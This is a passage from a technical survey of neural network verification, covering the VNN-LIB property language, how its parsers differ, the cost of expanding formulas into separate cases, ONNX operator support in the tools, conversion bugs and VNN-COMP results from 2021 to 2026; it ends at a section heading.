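Demarchi and colleagues described VNN-LIB in print only in 2023, when the competition had already used what they call a preliminary version for two years. They apply the name to the network and the property together, while most other researchers mean the property language alone. For the network, they allow 21 ONNX operators, four more than the draft of early 2021:

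| Group | Operators |
|---|---|
| Linear | Add, Sub, MatMul, Gemm, Concat |
| Activation | Relu, Elu, Celu, LeakyRelu, Sigmoid, Tanh, Softmax |
| Convolution | Conv |
| Pooling | AveragePool, MaxPool |
| Normalisation | BatchNormalization, LRN |
| Dropout | Dropout |
| Utility | Flatten, Reshape, Unsqueeze |

Gemm is a matrix multiplication with an added constant, and the utility operators change a tensor's shape without changing its values. Demarchi and colleagues chose the list to cover most networks in past competitions and in a public collection of ONNX models. They left out operators whose behaviour they thought was not understood well enough. Their converter, CoCoNet, has a `-check` option that tests whether a network conforms.

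They also restrict the standard to sequential networks, in which each layer feeds only the next. This excludes residual networks, where a value skips some layers and rejoins the main path later, even though the joining step is an ordinary Add. The competition had never applied that limit. In 2021, two years before the written standard, one of its benchmarks consisted of two residual networks for small colour images. The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN proposed it to encourage more general tools, and four tools solved instances from it.

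For tensors with several dimensions, Demarchi and colleagues permit two ways of naming a variable. The one they recommend lists the indices, so `X_0-2-5` is the element at position (0, 2, 5). The other, "unrolled" notation uses a single number, as competition files do. They say that this number follows row-major order, but the formula they print gives the opposite order, in which the first index changes fastest:

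printed: k = i₁ + d₁i₂ + d₁d₂i₃ + …
row-major, for three dimensions: k = d₂d₃i₁ + d₃i₂ + i₃

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the sizes of the dimensions. In a table with two rows and three columns, the element in row 0 and column 1 is number 1 in row-major order but number 2 by the printed formula. A programmer who followed the printed formula would attach many bounds in an image file to the wrong pixels. The two formulas agree for inputs that are already a flat list, such as those of ACAS Xu.

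Demarchi and colleagues differ from competition practice on two more points. They require the variable names to match the tensor names in the ONNX file, so a network whose input is called `image` would need variables that start with `image`. In the competition the letters X and Y serve for every network. The other point is more serious, because it concerns what the output constraints mean. Their example is a network for adaptive cruise control, which takes a car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, and returns an acceleration that must stay between −3 and 1. They treat the output constraints as the safe zone. By the competition's rule the file must describe a counterexample, so the same property has to become:

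```
(assert (or
  (and (<= Y_0 -3.0))
  (and (>= Y_0 1.0))
))
```

A file that asserted the safe zone directly would almost certainly yield sat.

### The instance list

Since the property file names no network, a third file connects the two. It is a plain list with one line per instance, which gives the network, the property and the time limit in seconds. An ACAS Xu line from 2021 has this form:

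```
ACASXU_run2a_4_2_batch_2000.onnx,prop_2.vnnlib,116
```

In the two-input example, a two-line list would pair the same network with the unit-square file on one line and the smaller-square file on the other.

Each benchmark's author chose its time limits, which could total at most six hours. That explains the 116-second limit, since 186 instances at 116 seconds each come to just under six hours. The residual networks had 72 images at five minutes each, which is exactly six hours. The limits affect the scores, because a tool that would need two minutes for an ACAS Xu proof gets zero points, the same as a tool that could never find it.

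The organisers published the results in the same form. In VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results*, the nnenum entry for the line above gives both file names, the verdict "holds" (unsat, in the later vocabulary) and a running time of 7.37 seconds. The organisers subtracted one second for the tool's start-up and counted 6.4. Venus proved the same property in 10.5 seconds, VeriNet in 41.1, OVAL in 62.5 and α,β-CROWN, the overall winner that year, in 64.8. Six others ran out of time. These figures are much better evidence than anything from 2020, because all the tools had the same network, region and time limit. The times still depend on the machine as well as the tool, since teams could choose between a computer with many processors and one of similar price with a graphics processor.

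Shared files did not immediately make the tools more widely applicable. The average tool entered three of the five benchmarks in 2020 and 5.5 of the nine in 2021, about 60% in both years, although the newer benchmarks included more kinds of network. VeriNet, ERAN and α,β-CROWN entered all nine, while RPM, a tool from Stanford, appears in the final tables only for ACAS Xu. The organisers removed its results for a benchmark of handwritten digits after the competition because it had misread the VNN-LIB files.

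## Reading the property file: parsers and dialects, 2021 to 2026

A verifier's parser reads the property file and turns its text into numbers before the search starts. Most tools need a box of inputs and a set of linear inequalities on the outputs. In 2021 RPM's developers made a parsing error on one benchmark and lost their results for it.

### From text to boxes and matrices

Take a network with two inputs and three outputs. After the declarations of the five variables, its property file contains:

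```
(assert (>= X_0 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_0 0.5))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (or
  (and (>= Y_1 Y_0))
  (and (>= Y_2 Y_0) (>= Y_2 3.0))
))
```

*TorchVNNLIB* (Ma, 2026) describes a program that converts such files to a binary format in five stages. The first stage cuts the text into brackets, operators, names and numbers, called tokens, so the line `(assert (>= X_0 -0.5))` becomes eight tokens. The second uses the brackets to build a tree, with the `or` above its two `and` groups and each `and` above its comparisons. The third simplifies the tree, so that an `and` with only one member becomes that member. The fourth puts the formula into disjunctive normal form, which this file is already in. The fifth separates input comparisons from output comparisons by the letter in the variable name and writes both as numbers.

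The input comparisons become a box, with X_0 between −0.5 and 0.5 and X_1 between 0 and 1. Each output comparison becomes a row (b, a₀, a₁, a₂), which stands for b + a₀y₀ + a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ ≥ 0:

```
case 1    Y_1 >= Y_0     ( 0, -1, 1, 0)
case 2    Y_2 >= Y_0     ( 0, -1, 0, 1)
          Y_2 >= 3       (-3,  0, 0, 1)
```

The query is now whether some input in the box makes every row of at least one case zero or positive. A verifier that computes bounds can use this form directly. If it finds that y₂ never exceeds 2.5 in the box, the last row is at most −0.5, so case 2 is impossible. It must still rule out case 1 before returning unsat.

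The signs are easy to get wrong. When explaining the row form, Ma rewrites x₀ ≥ −1 as −1 + x₀ ≥ 0, which means x₀ ≥ 1. The constant should be +1. The error doesn't affect the converter, because its code stores input bounds as a box and copies the −1 unchanged. If an input could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a tool with the same error in its code would search only the point x₀ = 1.

This layout also can't represent constraints such as y₀ ≤ x₀, because the rows have no columns for inputs, or x₀ ≤ x₁, because a box bounds each input separately. A case may contain both input and output constraints, as the database benchmark of 2021 required, but no single comparison may mix inputs and outputs.

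### Why the parsers diverged

Version 1.0 had no formal grammar and no official parser. According to Ladner and colleagues, the language was easy to parse, but every team had to write its own parser, and the tools ended up accepting slightly different syntax. Specialists disagree about what the language contained. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things version 1.0 could not express, while Roy and colleagues say version 2.0 offers the same arithmetic operations as its predecessor. No document could settle such a question until the formal grammar of version 2.0 appeared in December 2025.

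Stanley Bak wrote an example parser for the competition, with a function named `read_vnnlib_simple`. David Shriver, DNNV's lead author, later published a Python package, *vnnlib*, with a function of the same name that returns results in the same form, so a tool's developer could switch by changing one line. Shriver expected the package to read everything that Bak's parser did and more, including files compressed with gzip, bzip2 or lzma. In an early description on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, he hoped to have a stable release by the time teams proposed benchmarks for VNN-COMP 2023. Version 0.0.1 was still labelled as alpha software.

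Several other programs read the files in their own ways:

| Parser | What it reads | Known differences |
|---|---|---|
| Bak's example parser | competition files | accepts less than Shriver's package |
| DNNV | VNN-LIB 1.0 | also accepts if-then-else (`ite`) |
| Shriver's package, 0.0.1 | VNN-LIB 1.0, also compressed | slower than earlier scripts on some large files |
| CoCoNet | properties saved as `.smt2` files | variable names must match the ONNX file |
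| TorchVNNLIB | VNN-LIB 1.0 with nested `and` and `or` | no strict inequalities in its published code |
| SobolBox | VNN-LIB 1.0 | uses the SMT solver Z3 to find the input bounds |
| Agate | VNN-LIB 2.0 | no strict inequalities in mid-2026 |

Three of these seven are Shriver's work, but they differ in the syntax they accept. The release notes in *dlshriver/DNNV* (2021) record the addition of `ite`, which competition files don't use. Agate, Shriver's new verifier, entered the 2026 competition with a custom parser that could not read `<` or `>`.

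A developer whose parser doesn't support `>` can reject the file or read `>` as `>=`. Reading it as `>=` keeps proofs sound, because it only adds possible violations. But it can make a true property unprovable if an output can reach its limit without exceeding it. Competition files rarely contain strict inequalities, which may be why some parsers still don't support them.

SobolBox avoids writing a parser by passing the file to a program that already reads SMT-LIB. Ma considered the same approach but rejected it because general SMT libraries are slow for this purpose and their output is awkward to convert into matrices.

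Small differences in notation can also stop a parser. Roy and colleagues illustrate version 1.0 with the constraint `(<= 0.0 X0)`, which puts the number first and has no underscore in the variable name. Their example may be shorthand, but the code that Ma prints could not read it. For common kinds of file, that code skips the tree and compares each line with fixed text patterns, which match only if the variable comes first and has a name such as `X_0`. For other files, it builds the tree and reads the variable's number from the third character of the name onwards, but `X0` has only two characters. The code would also fail on `X_0-2-5`, the notation that Demarchi and colleagues recommend for tensors with several dimensions. CoCoNet can attach an existing property file to a network only if both use the same names for inputs and outputs.

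Programs that write VNN-LIB have to allow for these differences. CAISAR, a platform that passes one specification to several verifiers, added VNN-LIB output in June 2023 "as supported by" nnenum and α,β-CROWN, according to the release notes in OCaml's *caisar* (2024). Test output in CAISAR's code, hosted by Frama-C, shows a separate variant for the verifier PyRAT in addition to the general VNN-LIB one. Another file in the Frama-C repository applies a step called `vars_on_lhs_of_relop`, which, judging by its name, moves variables to the left-hand side of each comparison. Since 0 ≤ x and x ≥ 0 are mathematically the same, this step is useful only if the receiving program treats the two orders differently.

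The parser's version numbers are also easy to confuse with those of the language. PyPI's *VNN-LIB Python* describes a newer parser under the old package name, `vnnlib`. Package version 0.0.1 reads VNN-LIB 1.0, while versions 1.0.x read VNN-LIB 2.0. Old competition files therefore need version 0.0.1, but an installation script that doesn't specify a version now installs a parser for VNN-LIB 2.0.

### The cost of disjunctive normal form

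Disjunctive normal form gives the verifier a list of separate cases, but a parser may have to multiply the formula out to get there. With two clauses of two alternatives each, the result has four cases:

(A or B) and (C or D) = (A and C) or (A and D) or (B and C) or (B and D)

Every case picks one alternative from each clause, so k clauses of m alternatives expand to mᵏ cases.

Suppose a vehicle runs pictures from five cameras through the same ten-class classifier and is safe as long as at least one picture gets the right class. A violation occurs only if the classifier gets all five pictures wrong, and it can get each one wrong in nine ways. Written as a nested formula, the output condition has 5 × 9 = 45 inequalities. Expanded into separate cases, it has 9⁵ = 59,049 cases of five inequalities each, or 295,245 inequalities. A verifier that took a hundredth of a second per case would need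 almost ten minutes, and a sixth camera would raise that to about an hour and a half.

Some of the cases may be redundant. One of Ma's examples of a difficult file contains this group:

```
(and (or (>= X_0 -1.0) (>= X_0 -0.5))
     (<= X_0 1.0)
     (>= Y_0 Y_1))
```

Multiplying out gives one case for inputs from −1 to 1 and another for inputs from −0.5 to 1, both with the same output condition. The second region lies inside the first, so a tool that checks both cases covers the second region twice. The simplifications Ma lists remove exact duplicates but not overlaps like this.

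In practice few files need much expansion. Ma sorted 1,000 property files from VNN-COMP 2024 by their structure:

| Structure | Files |
|---|---|
| no `or` | 580 |
| `or` over output constraints only | 245 |
| `or` over input regions only | 92 |
| one `or` over inputs and another over outputs | 34 |
| one `or` over complete cases | 21 |
| deeper nesting or unusual constraints | 28 |

Only the last group and the 34 files with two separate `or`s need multiplying out. For the 34, the product has only two factors, so ten input boxes and nine rival classes, for example, make 90 cases. The counts deserve some caution because Ma names MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as typical of files without an `or`, although a full robustness query for ten digits has nine alternatives. The low share of nested files also doesn't measure how often people want such properties, since benchmark authors knew which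 pattern the competition required.

A verifier can also avoid the expansion. Give each comparison a value that is zero or positive exactly when the comparison holds, such as y₁ − y₀ for y₁ ≥ y₀. An `and` holds when the smallest value among its members is at least zero, and an `or` holds when the largest is. For the five cameras this gives a single number:

s = min over cameras ( max over rival classes ( rival's score − right class's score ) )

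A violation exists exactly when some input makes s ≥ 0. Computing s takes 45 subtractions, five maxima and one minimum, which a tool can add to the end of the network as extra layers. Agate takes a similar approach, combining the network and the property into one model for the whole query, whereas the related tool DNNF works on subproblems separately. But bounds can loosen as a verifier carries them through the extra layers.

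### How long parsing takes

Ma wrote the converter after waiting for tools to load properties while working on VNN-COMP 2024. An average property took about 152 milliseconds to load from text, compared with 1.4 milliseconds from the format of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and 2.1 milliseconds from the compressed format of NumPy, a library for numerical arrays. The speed-ups were about 100 and 70 times, respectively.

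Ma doesn't identify the parser that averaged 152 milliseconds, the machine it ran on or the files it read. Other figures in the same account suggest that this parser was slow. Ma's own general parser takes about 12.5 milliseconds per file, and the pattern-matching route takes 0.8. Converting and saving 100 ACAS Xu properties took 2.31 seconds, or about 23 milliseconds each. Loading the binary format is about nine times as fast as using the 12.5-millisecond parser. A later version of *TorchVNNLIB* repeats the loading times without identifying the slower parser, the machine or the files.

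The gain is small compared with verification time. At 152 milliseconds each, parsing the 186 ACAS Xu instances takes 28 seconds, while their time limits add up to six hours. The gain matters more when a researcher reruns short experiments hundreds of times, or when files are very large, such as those for big colour images. The competition makes no allowance for large files. Ladner and colleagues measured each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and adjusted the time limits accordingly, so a tool that takes a minute to read a huge property file presumably has a minute less for verification.

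*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025), the message that announced the new language and its parsers on 14 December 2025, reports a much larger speed-up. Daggitt, who co-wrote the standard, said that benchmarking had found the new parsers between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those of "some existing solvers". The message does not name the solvers, test files or machine, so readers cannot repeat the comparison from it. The wide range suggests that the solvers' own parsers differ greatly in speed, or that some slow down badly on large files.

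Converted files can save time even with a slow parser, because the original only has to be parsed once. Shriver's package could already save a parsed property for later use. But the verifier then reads the converted file, so anyone repeating the result also needs to know which program made that file and from which original.

### A proof of the wrong statement

An error in any of these steps can lead the verifier to a correct proof of a statement that isn't in the file. If a parser drops a constraint or makes the box too large, the query gains solutions. The tool may then report a false counterexample, which the organisers can reject by checking it against the original file. If the parser drops a case or makes the box too small, the query loses solutions, and the tool may "prove" a false property. This error is much harder to catch, because somebody has to find a real counterexample, usually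 with another tool.

The code that Ma prints has an error of the less dangerous kind. If a file gives two lower bounds for the same input, the parser should keep the tighter one, since both must hold, but it keeps the later one. With `(>= X_0 0.0)` followed by `(>= X_0 -1.0)`, the box wrongly includes values from −1 to 0. A proof for the larger box also covers the correct one, but a counterexample may lie outside the region the file describes.

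A more serious risk is that Ma reads `(>= Y_0 Y_1)` as a condition the network must satisfy, whereas under the competition's rule the file describes a violation. The sample program for using the converted files reports success as soon as the verifier succeeds on one case, but the competition's rule allows unsat only if every case is impossible. For the file at the start of this section, even with the numbers converted correctly, the program would treat ruling out case 2 as a proof when case 1 could still have a counterexample.

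When Ma tested the conversion, the pattern-matching route and the general parser gave exactly the same numbers on the 972 files with common structures. This is good evidence against slips in the code, but one person wrote both routes, so a misunderstanding of the language could affect both. Ma also compared the general parser with α,β-CROWN's parser, which is a more independent check. A parser shared by all tools would end the differences between dialects, but it would also remove this kind of check, because any mistake in the parser would affect every tool.

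Tools that read version 1.0 could only be tested. Roy and colleagues point out that without a formal definition of what a query means, nobody can prove that a solver reads the query correctly, or that a transformation such as the expansion into cases preserves its meaning.

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem on the network's side. A network may exist as a training program, an exported ONNX graph and a verifier's internal copy, and a proof about one of these doesn't automatically apply to the others. The paper gives the example of a verifier that assumes the wrong padding (the values added around the edge of an image before a convolution) and so produces a certificate for a different computation from the intended one.

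TorchLean works inside Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small core program checks every proof. The user defines the network once, as a graph in which each operator has an exact mathematical meaning, and both execution and verification refer to that graph. Before TorchLean accepts an "unsat" result from an outside verifier, the verifier has to supply a certificate, which is data that Lean can check against the graph. A bug in the verifier should then lead to a rejected certificate instead of a false proof. Programs that run outside Lean, including the fast routines for graphics processors, remain unproved, and TorchLean marks them as such.

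George and colleagues have tried this on parts of ONNX and VNN-LIB problems in the style of VNN-COMP, which is far from certifying a full competition. Errors can still enter when a file is imported. TorchLean's specification treats a tensor as a function from positions to values, with no storage order, so it leaves no room for a mix-up between row-major and column-major numbering, but the program that maps `X_1024` in a VNN-LIB file to a pixel can still introduce one. Lean would then check a proof about the wrong pixel. The user can at least compare the imported statement in Lean with the original file.

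## Which ONNX networks the tools can run, 2021 to 2026

A verifier can parse a property correctly but not support the network it applies to. In pyNeVer, a Python verification package, the converter accepts every layer in the VNN-LIB standard of Demarchi and colleagues, including Sigmoid and Softmax. The verification algorithms support only fully connected and convolutional networks with Relu, so pyNeVer can load a network with a Softmax in the middle but can't verify it.

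### A bounding rule for every operator

A program that runs a network computes each operator's output for one input, but a verifier needs a rule for each operator that takes a set of inputs and returns a set containing every possible output. The output set may be larger than necessary, but if it misses any possible output, the verifier may report a false proof.

Relu is easy to bound. If x lies between −1 and 2, Relu(x) lies between 0 and 2, and no tighter range is correct. Many verifiers also track how the output depends on x, using the fact that Relu(x) is never below 0 or x, and never above the line (2/3)(x + 1) that joins the two ends of the curve. If the verifier splits the range at zero, these bounds become exact, since Relu is a straight line on each side.

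Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

If Softmax receives two scores that each lie between 0 and 1, the true range of either output is 0.27 to 0.73. A tool that only has separate rules for the exponential, the sum and the division gets 1 to 2.72 for the numerator and 2 to 5.44 for the denominator, so its range for the output is 0.18 to 1.36. That range is sound, but it includes values above 1, which Softmax never produces. At the end of a classifier, a tool can drop the Softmax because it doesn't change which class scores highest. In a transformer, Softmax sits inside the attention layers, so the tool needs a good rule for it.

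The ONNX operator Sign returns −1 for negative numbers, 1 for positive numbers and 0 for zero, and a sound rule has to include all three values. If x lies between −0.01 and 0.01, Relu's output can vary by only 0.01, but Sign's can vary by 2. Binarised networks, which restrict most weights and intermediate values to −1 and 1 to save memory, apply Sign in many layers. If a neuron adds up a hundred Sign outputs that could each be −1 or 1, simple bounds put the sum anywhere from −100 to 100. Sign's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so attacks that follow the slope towards a counterexample get no direction from it.

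Slice, which cuts a piece out of a tensor, is hard to support for a different reason. Since opset 10, the start and end positions have been inputs to the node, so another part of the network can compute them from the data. The slice might then return three values for one image and five for another, so a verifier that stores a lower and an upper bound for each value has no fixed number of bounds to store. Slice is easy to handle when the positions are constants. Agate, David Shriver's verifier, supported most common operators in 2026 but none whose output shape depends on the input.

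Support can also differ between methods within one tool. *NNV* (2020), which introduced a MATLAB verifier from Vanderbilt University, lists exact analysis for Relu and for Satlin, which limits values to between 0 and 1. It lists only over-approximation, an incomplete method, for sigmoid and tanh.

### Attributes and opsets

Even a tool that supports an operator may misread a particular node. A fully connected layer can appear in an ONNX file as a MatMul followed by an Add, or as a single Gemm. Gemm has an attribute, `transB`, that determines whether to swap the rows and columns of the weight matrix before multiplying. With the weights [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and the input (1, 0), the product is (1, 2) without the swap and (1, 3) with it. If an importer ignores `transB`, a non-square matrix causes an error because the sizes don't match, but with a square matrix the importer builds a different network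 without reporting an error.

The opset version can also change the result without raising an error. For example, if a Softmax node receives a tensor of shape 1 × 2 × 3 and leaves its `axis` attribute at the default, opset 12 normalises all six values together, while opset 13 normalises each group of three. Six equal scores therefore give outputs of 1/6 under opset 12 and 1/3 under opset 13.

Some vendors outside verification document support at this level of detail. *Supported onnx ops*, from the chip maker Qualcomm, lists the supported versions of each operator and any restrictions. Eight versions of Reshape are supported, but only with the default setting for zeros in the target shape, and Resize works only on tensors with three to five dimensions. The competition teams' descriptions of their tools, which Ladner and colleagues reprint, are much less detailed.

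Old files can fail too. *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* (2026), which uses AI agents to test neural network compilers, describes an importer in the GeneSys compiler that replaces each model with the result of ONNX's shape inference. For models below opset 7, that result is empty, and the importer reads it without checking.

### How the tools load a network

Many of the fastest verifiers are built on PyTorch, which can write ONNX files much more easily than it can read them. *TorchONNX*, an account by a researcher who spent two years with verification benchmarks, calls exporting flawless and importing fragmented. The existing converter, onnx2pytorch, loops through the ONNX nodes every time the network runs. The α,β-CROWN team maintains its own copy with several fixes, but Verified-Intelligence's *ONNX to PyTorch* still warns of unexpected results for batch sizes above 1. Verifier developers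 need to test this case because branch and bound on a graphics processor usually handles many pieces of the region as one batch.

NNV offers two routes. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* recommends MATLAB's own importer followed by a conversion to NNV's layers:

```
dlnet = importNetworkFromONNX('model.onnx',
                              InputDataFormats='BCSS');
net = matlab2nnv(dlnet);
```

In the first route, the user has to tell MATLAB what the input dimensions mean, because an ONNX file gives the size of each dimension but usually not its meaning. The code `BCSS` means batch, channels and two spatial dimensions, while plain lists of numbers use `BC`. The other route is a direct converter, `onnx2nnv`.

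The property file must then match the imported network. MATLAB stores arrays column by column, but competition files number pixels row by row. If a program copies the bounds for a 32 × 32 image into a MATLAB array in storage order, `X_1` moves from the second column of the first row to the second row of the first column. The bounds then form a box around an image flipped along its diagonal, and no error message appears. Since release R2026a, MATLAB users can avoid importing the network by using an add-on that verifies the ONNX files in their native form, as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates.

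Developers who write their own graph reader must reimplement each operator from its written definition. *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* reports a mistake in one such reimplementation, in ONNX-MLIR, a compiler for ONNX files. The operator SpaceToDepth moves small blocks of pixels into extra channels. Suppose one channel holds the block a, b, c, d and another holds e, f, g, h. ONNX orders the new channels by position in the block first, which gives a, e, b, f, c, g, d, h. ONNX-MLIR kept the original channels together and returned a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h. The output has the right shape and contains all the values, so the mistake can be found only by comparing the numbers with the correct output.

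SobolBox needs no rules for individual operators because it runs the ONNX file as a black box, sampling inputs and searching for the most extreme outputs. It can therefore try any network with up to 21,201 varying inputs. But the search can miss the true extremes, so its "unsat" answers are not proofs, as its developer acknowledges. On the 2026 image-generation benchmark, nine of SobolBox's "unsat" answers were not refuted, one more than any other tool had, but the organisers penalised two of its other answers.

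### How often conversion fails

The best statistics are about exporting a trained network to ONNX, the step before verification. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) analysed 200 resolved bug reports, half from PyTorch's exporter and half from TensorFlow's. About three quarters of the failures arose where the exporter replaces each framework operation with ONNX operators. The exporter crashed in 56% of the reports, and in 33% it produced a valid file that computed something different from the original network.

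Jajal and colleagues also converted networks themselves and compared outputs before and after, because bug reports don't show how often an ordinary export goes wrong. Outputs differed by 10⁻⁷ or more, a strict threshold, in only 20 of 1,605 real networks (1%), against 320 of 3,544 randomly generated ones (9%). The errors seemed to depend on unusual sequences of operators rather than single operators. Large ONNX releases did not clearly lead to more failures, even though the first 18 opsets added 149 operators and updated others 217 times.

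These rates are for conversion into ONNX, whereas verifiers convert out of it, so they are only a rough guide to the verifiers' importers. If the exporter changes the network, every tool receives the same wrong file and the comparison is still fair, although the proofs don't apply to the original network. The comparison is not fair when one verifier's importer makes the change, because that tool then checks a different network from the others.

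Exporters can also add operators that a network does not need. Jajal and colleagues give the example of PyTorch's `max`, which finds the largest value in each row and its position. In ONNX this becomes two operators, ReduceMax and ArgMax, so a tool that does not support ArgMax may reject the file even if the network never uses the position. Optimisation can also make a file unusable for some tools. ONNX Runtime can merge a Conv and the Relu after it into one FusedConv, an ONNX Runtime operator that is not part of the ONNX standard. If the optimised file is published, tools that support only the standard operators cannot run it.

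Optimisers also have bugs. In two weeks of automated testing, *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) found 56 previously unknown bugs, 16 of them in ONNX Runtime. Developers confirmed nine bugs in ONNX Runtime's optimisations. These bugs matter for verification because the competition uses ONNX Runtime to determine a network's outputs.

A file can also export without errors and fail only when another program opens it. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports five defects encountered while following only documented instructions, two of which appeared only at loading. Another was in the ONNX parser of TensorRT, Nvidia's program for running networks. The parser rejected an operator that turns 8-bit integers back into ordinary numbers. The operator used one scale for the whole tensor, but the parser checked for an axis that such a scale doesn't have. These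 defects didn't alter any reported rate, but they removed whole rows from the results. Gaps in the tables of a verifier competition can have similar causes.

### Coverage in 2026

Ladner and colleagues count the benchmarks each tool took part in, and their counts range from 11 for Bright and SobolBox to 25 for Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. The counts are meant to cover the regular track, but that track has only 24 benchmarks. For six tools, the count is one higher than the number of results tables that include the tool. The tables give a range of 11 to 24.

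The number of tools with results falls as the networks get larger or less conventional:

| Benchmark | Network | Tools with results | Most properties proved by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected, Relu | 13 | 139 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 | convolutional and residual, Relu, BatchNorm | 9 | 127 of 200 |
| ViT | image transformers, Softmax | 6 | 200 of 200 |
| YOLO | object detector, residual, Relu, Sigmoid | 5 | 66 of 72 |
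| VGG16 | convolutional, Relu, MaxPool, 138 million parameters | 4 | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic signs | binarised convolutions, Sign, MaxPool | 3 | 0 of 45 |

A tool's absence from the third column doesn't prove that it can't support the network, because Ladner and colleagues leave a tool out of a table if it timed out on every instance. VGG16 contains no operation more unusual than max pooling, and the developers of ACT, nnenum and NNV all name it among their benchmarks, but none of the three tools appears in its table. The network may have been too large for them. CORA's team lists 17 benchmarks of the regular track, but CORA appears in 13 tables. One of the missing four is CIFAR-100, which the team had also entered a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

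The teams' own lists aren't fully reliable either. nnenum's list for 2026 is identical to the one Kaulen and colleagues printed for 2025, and it omits two benchmarks for which nnenum has results. Bright's developers say that it supports fully connected and convolutional networks with Relu, but it also solved 61% of the CIFAR-100 instances, whose networks have residual connections and batch normalisation as well. A tool can rank above one that runs more benchmarks if it solves most of the instances it can load. Bright, with results on 11 benchmarks, finished seventh overall, one place above n2v, which has results on 20.

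The traffic-sign networks have the longest record of poor support. Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, proposed them after learning from the organisers that no tool of the 2022 competition could handle them. Marabou already had an extension for Sign, but it didn't cover binarised convolutions. In 2023, four of seven tools returned answers:

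| Tool | Valid counterexamples, 2023 | Penalised answers, 2023 | Valid counterexamples, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 39 | 3 | 36 |
| NeuralSAT | 31 | 4 | no entry in the table |
| Marabou | 18 | 1 | did not compete |
| PyRAT | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | did not exist | | 22 |

No tool proved any property in either year, which is consistent with Sign being hard to bound. NeuralSAT found 31 counterexamples on these networks in 2023 and entered the whole regular track in 2026, so missing support alone does not easily explain its absence from the 2026 table.

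A high score on an unusual network also needs checking. On the image transformers, ACT answered "unsat" on all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123 and no other tool on more than 111. The organisers accept an "unsat" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed most of the instances for which they could find counterexamples. The designers warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have a much better method for transformers or a faulty bounding rule for one of their operators, and this benchmark can't distinguish the two. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks that year.

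### What independent comparisons found

In the competition, developers adapt their own tools to known benchmarks, so a tool probably handles more networks there than it would for an outsider. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, used CPU and GPU verifiers to check the local robustness of image classifiers. They found that different tools did best on different networks, data sets and values of ε, and that some did not work on every type of network. They recommend running several tools in parallel or choosing one for each problem, which is practical only if the tools accept the same files.

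*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports that Reluplex and BaB failed on the team's own network. The team attributes this to limited support, since many tools handle only ReLU with fully connected and convolutional layers. Installing the tools, connecting them to the network and finding enough computing power also took substantial effort. Reluplex and BaB are both old, so their failure is weak evidence about the leading tools of 2026. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) could translate only fully connected layers for Reluplex, while ERAN already accepted convolutions, sigmoids and batch normalisation.

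### Networks altered to suit the tools

Someone whose network contains an unsupported operator can give up or change the network. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) gives an example of each from outside verification. The team could not export one language model to ONNX because it used an operator called a triangular solve. Replacing the layers that used the operator would have meant testing a different model, so the team dropped the model from the test. For a second model, the team rewrote an attention call that the exporter rejected. The new version made the same choices on ten test questions, although the probabilities shifted slightly.

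Benchmark designers in VNN-COMP have often changed the network, some because VNN-LIB 1.0 couldn't express their property and others because verifiers couldn't handle the architecture.

The gentlest change leaves the function as it was. Two-level lattice (TLL) networks compute several paths side by side, but many tools accept only a single chain of fully connected layers. James Ferlez, who proposed the TLL benchmark, therefore stacks the paths. If one path multiplies by a matrix A and another by B, the stacked layer multiplies by

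```
[ A  0 ]
[ 0  B ]
```

The zeros keep the paths separate, so the outputs don't change, but the stacked matrix grows quickly. Ten paths with 100 × 100 matrices have 100,000 weights in total, while the stacked matrix has a million, of which 90% are zeros. The largest networks in the benchmark have 67 million parameters. The same problem might be much easier to verify with a tool that could read the parallel paths directly.

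The image transformers use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the current values and divides by their spread. The mean and spread depend on the input, so with layer normalisation a verifier has to bound a division by an uncertain number. After training, batch normalisation only multiplies by and adds constants. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the benchmark, also limited the networks to two or three layers with three attention heads. The same team built the YOLO benchmark, replacing most of the original object detector with a much smaller network.

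In the NN4Sys benchmark, the original design for looking up database positions is a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction decides which network runs next. Verifiers don't support this switch, so the benchmark's designers trained one larger network to do the whole lookup. A proof about that network does not apply to the tree, because the two were trained separately and can give different answers for the same key.

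The LSNC benchmark tests whether tools can prove that a neural controller keeps a small flying vehicle stable. The vehicle's true equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, so the designers trained a shallow Relu network to approximate them, leaving Relu as the only nonlinear operator in the ONNX file. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and no other tool proved any of the properties. Each proof covers the controller together with the approximate physics, so a guarantee for the real equations also requires a bound on the approximation error.

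## Benchmarks rewritten to fit the property language, 2022 to 2025

Some benchmark designers changed their networks because VNN-LIB 1.0, as the competition used it, couldn't express the properties they wanted to check. They built part of the property into the ONNX file, leaving only a box of inputs and a few linear inequalities on the outputs for the property file.

### What a 1.0 file could not express

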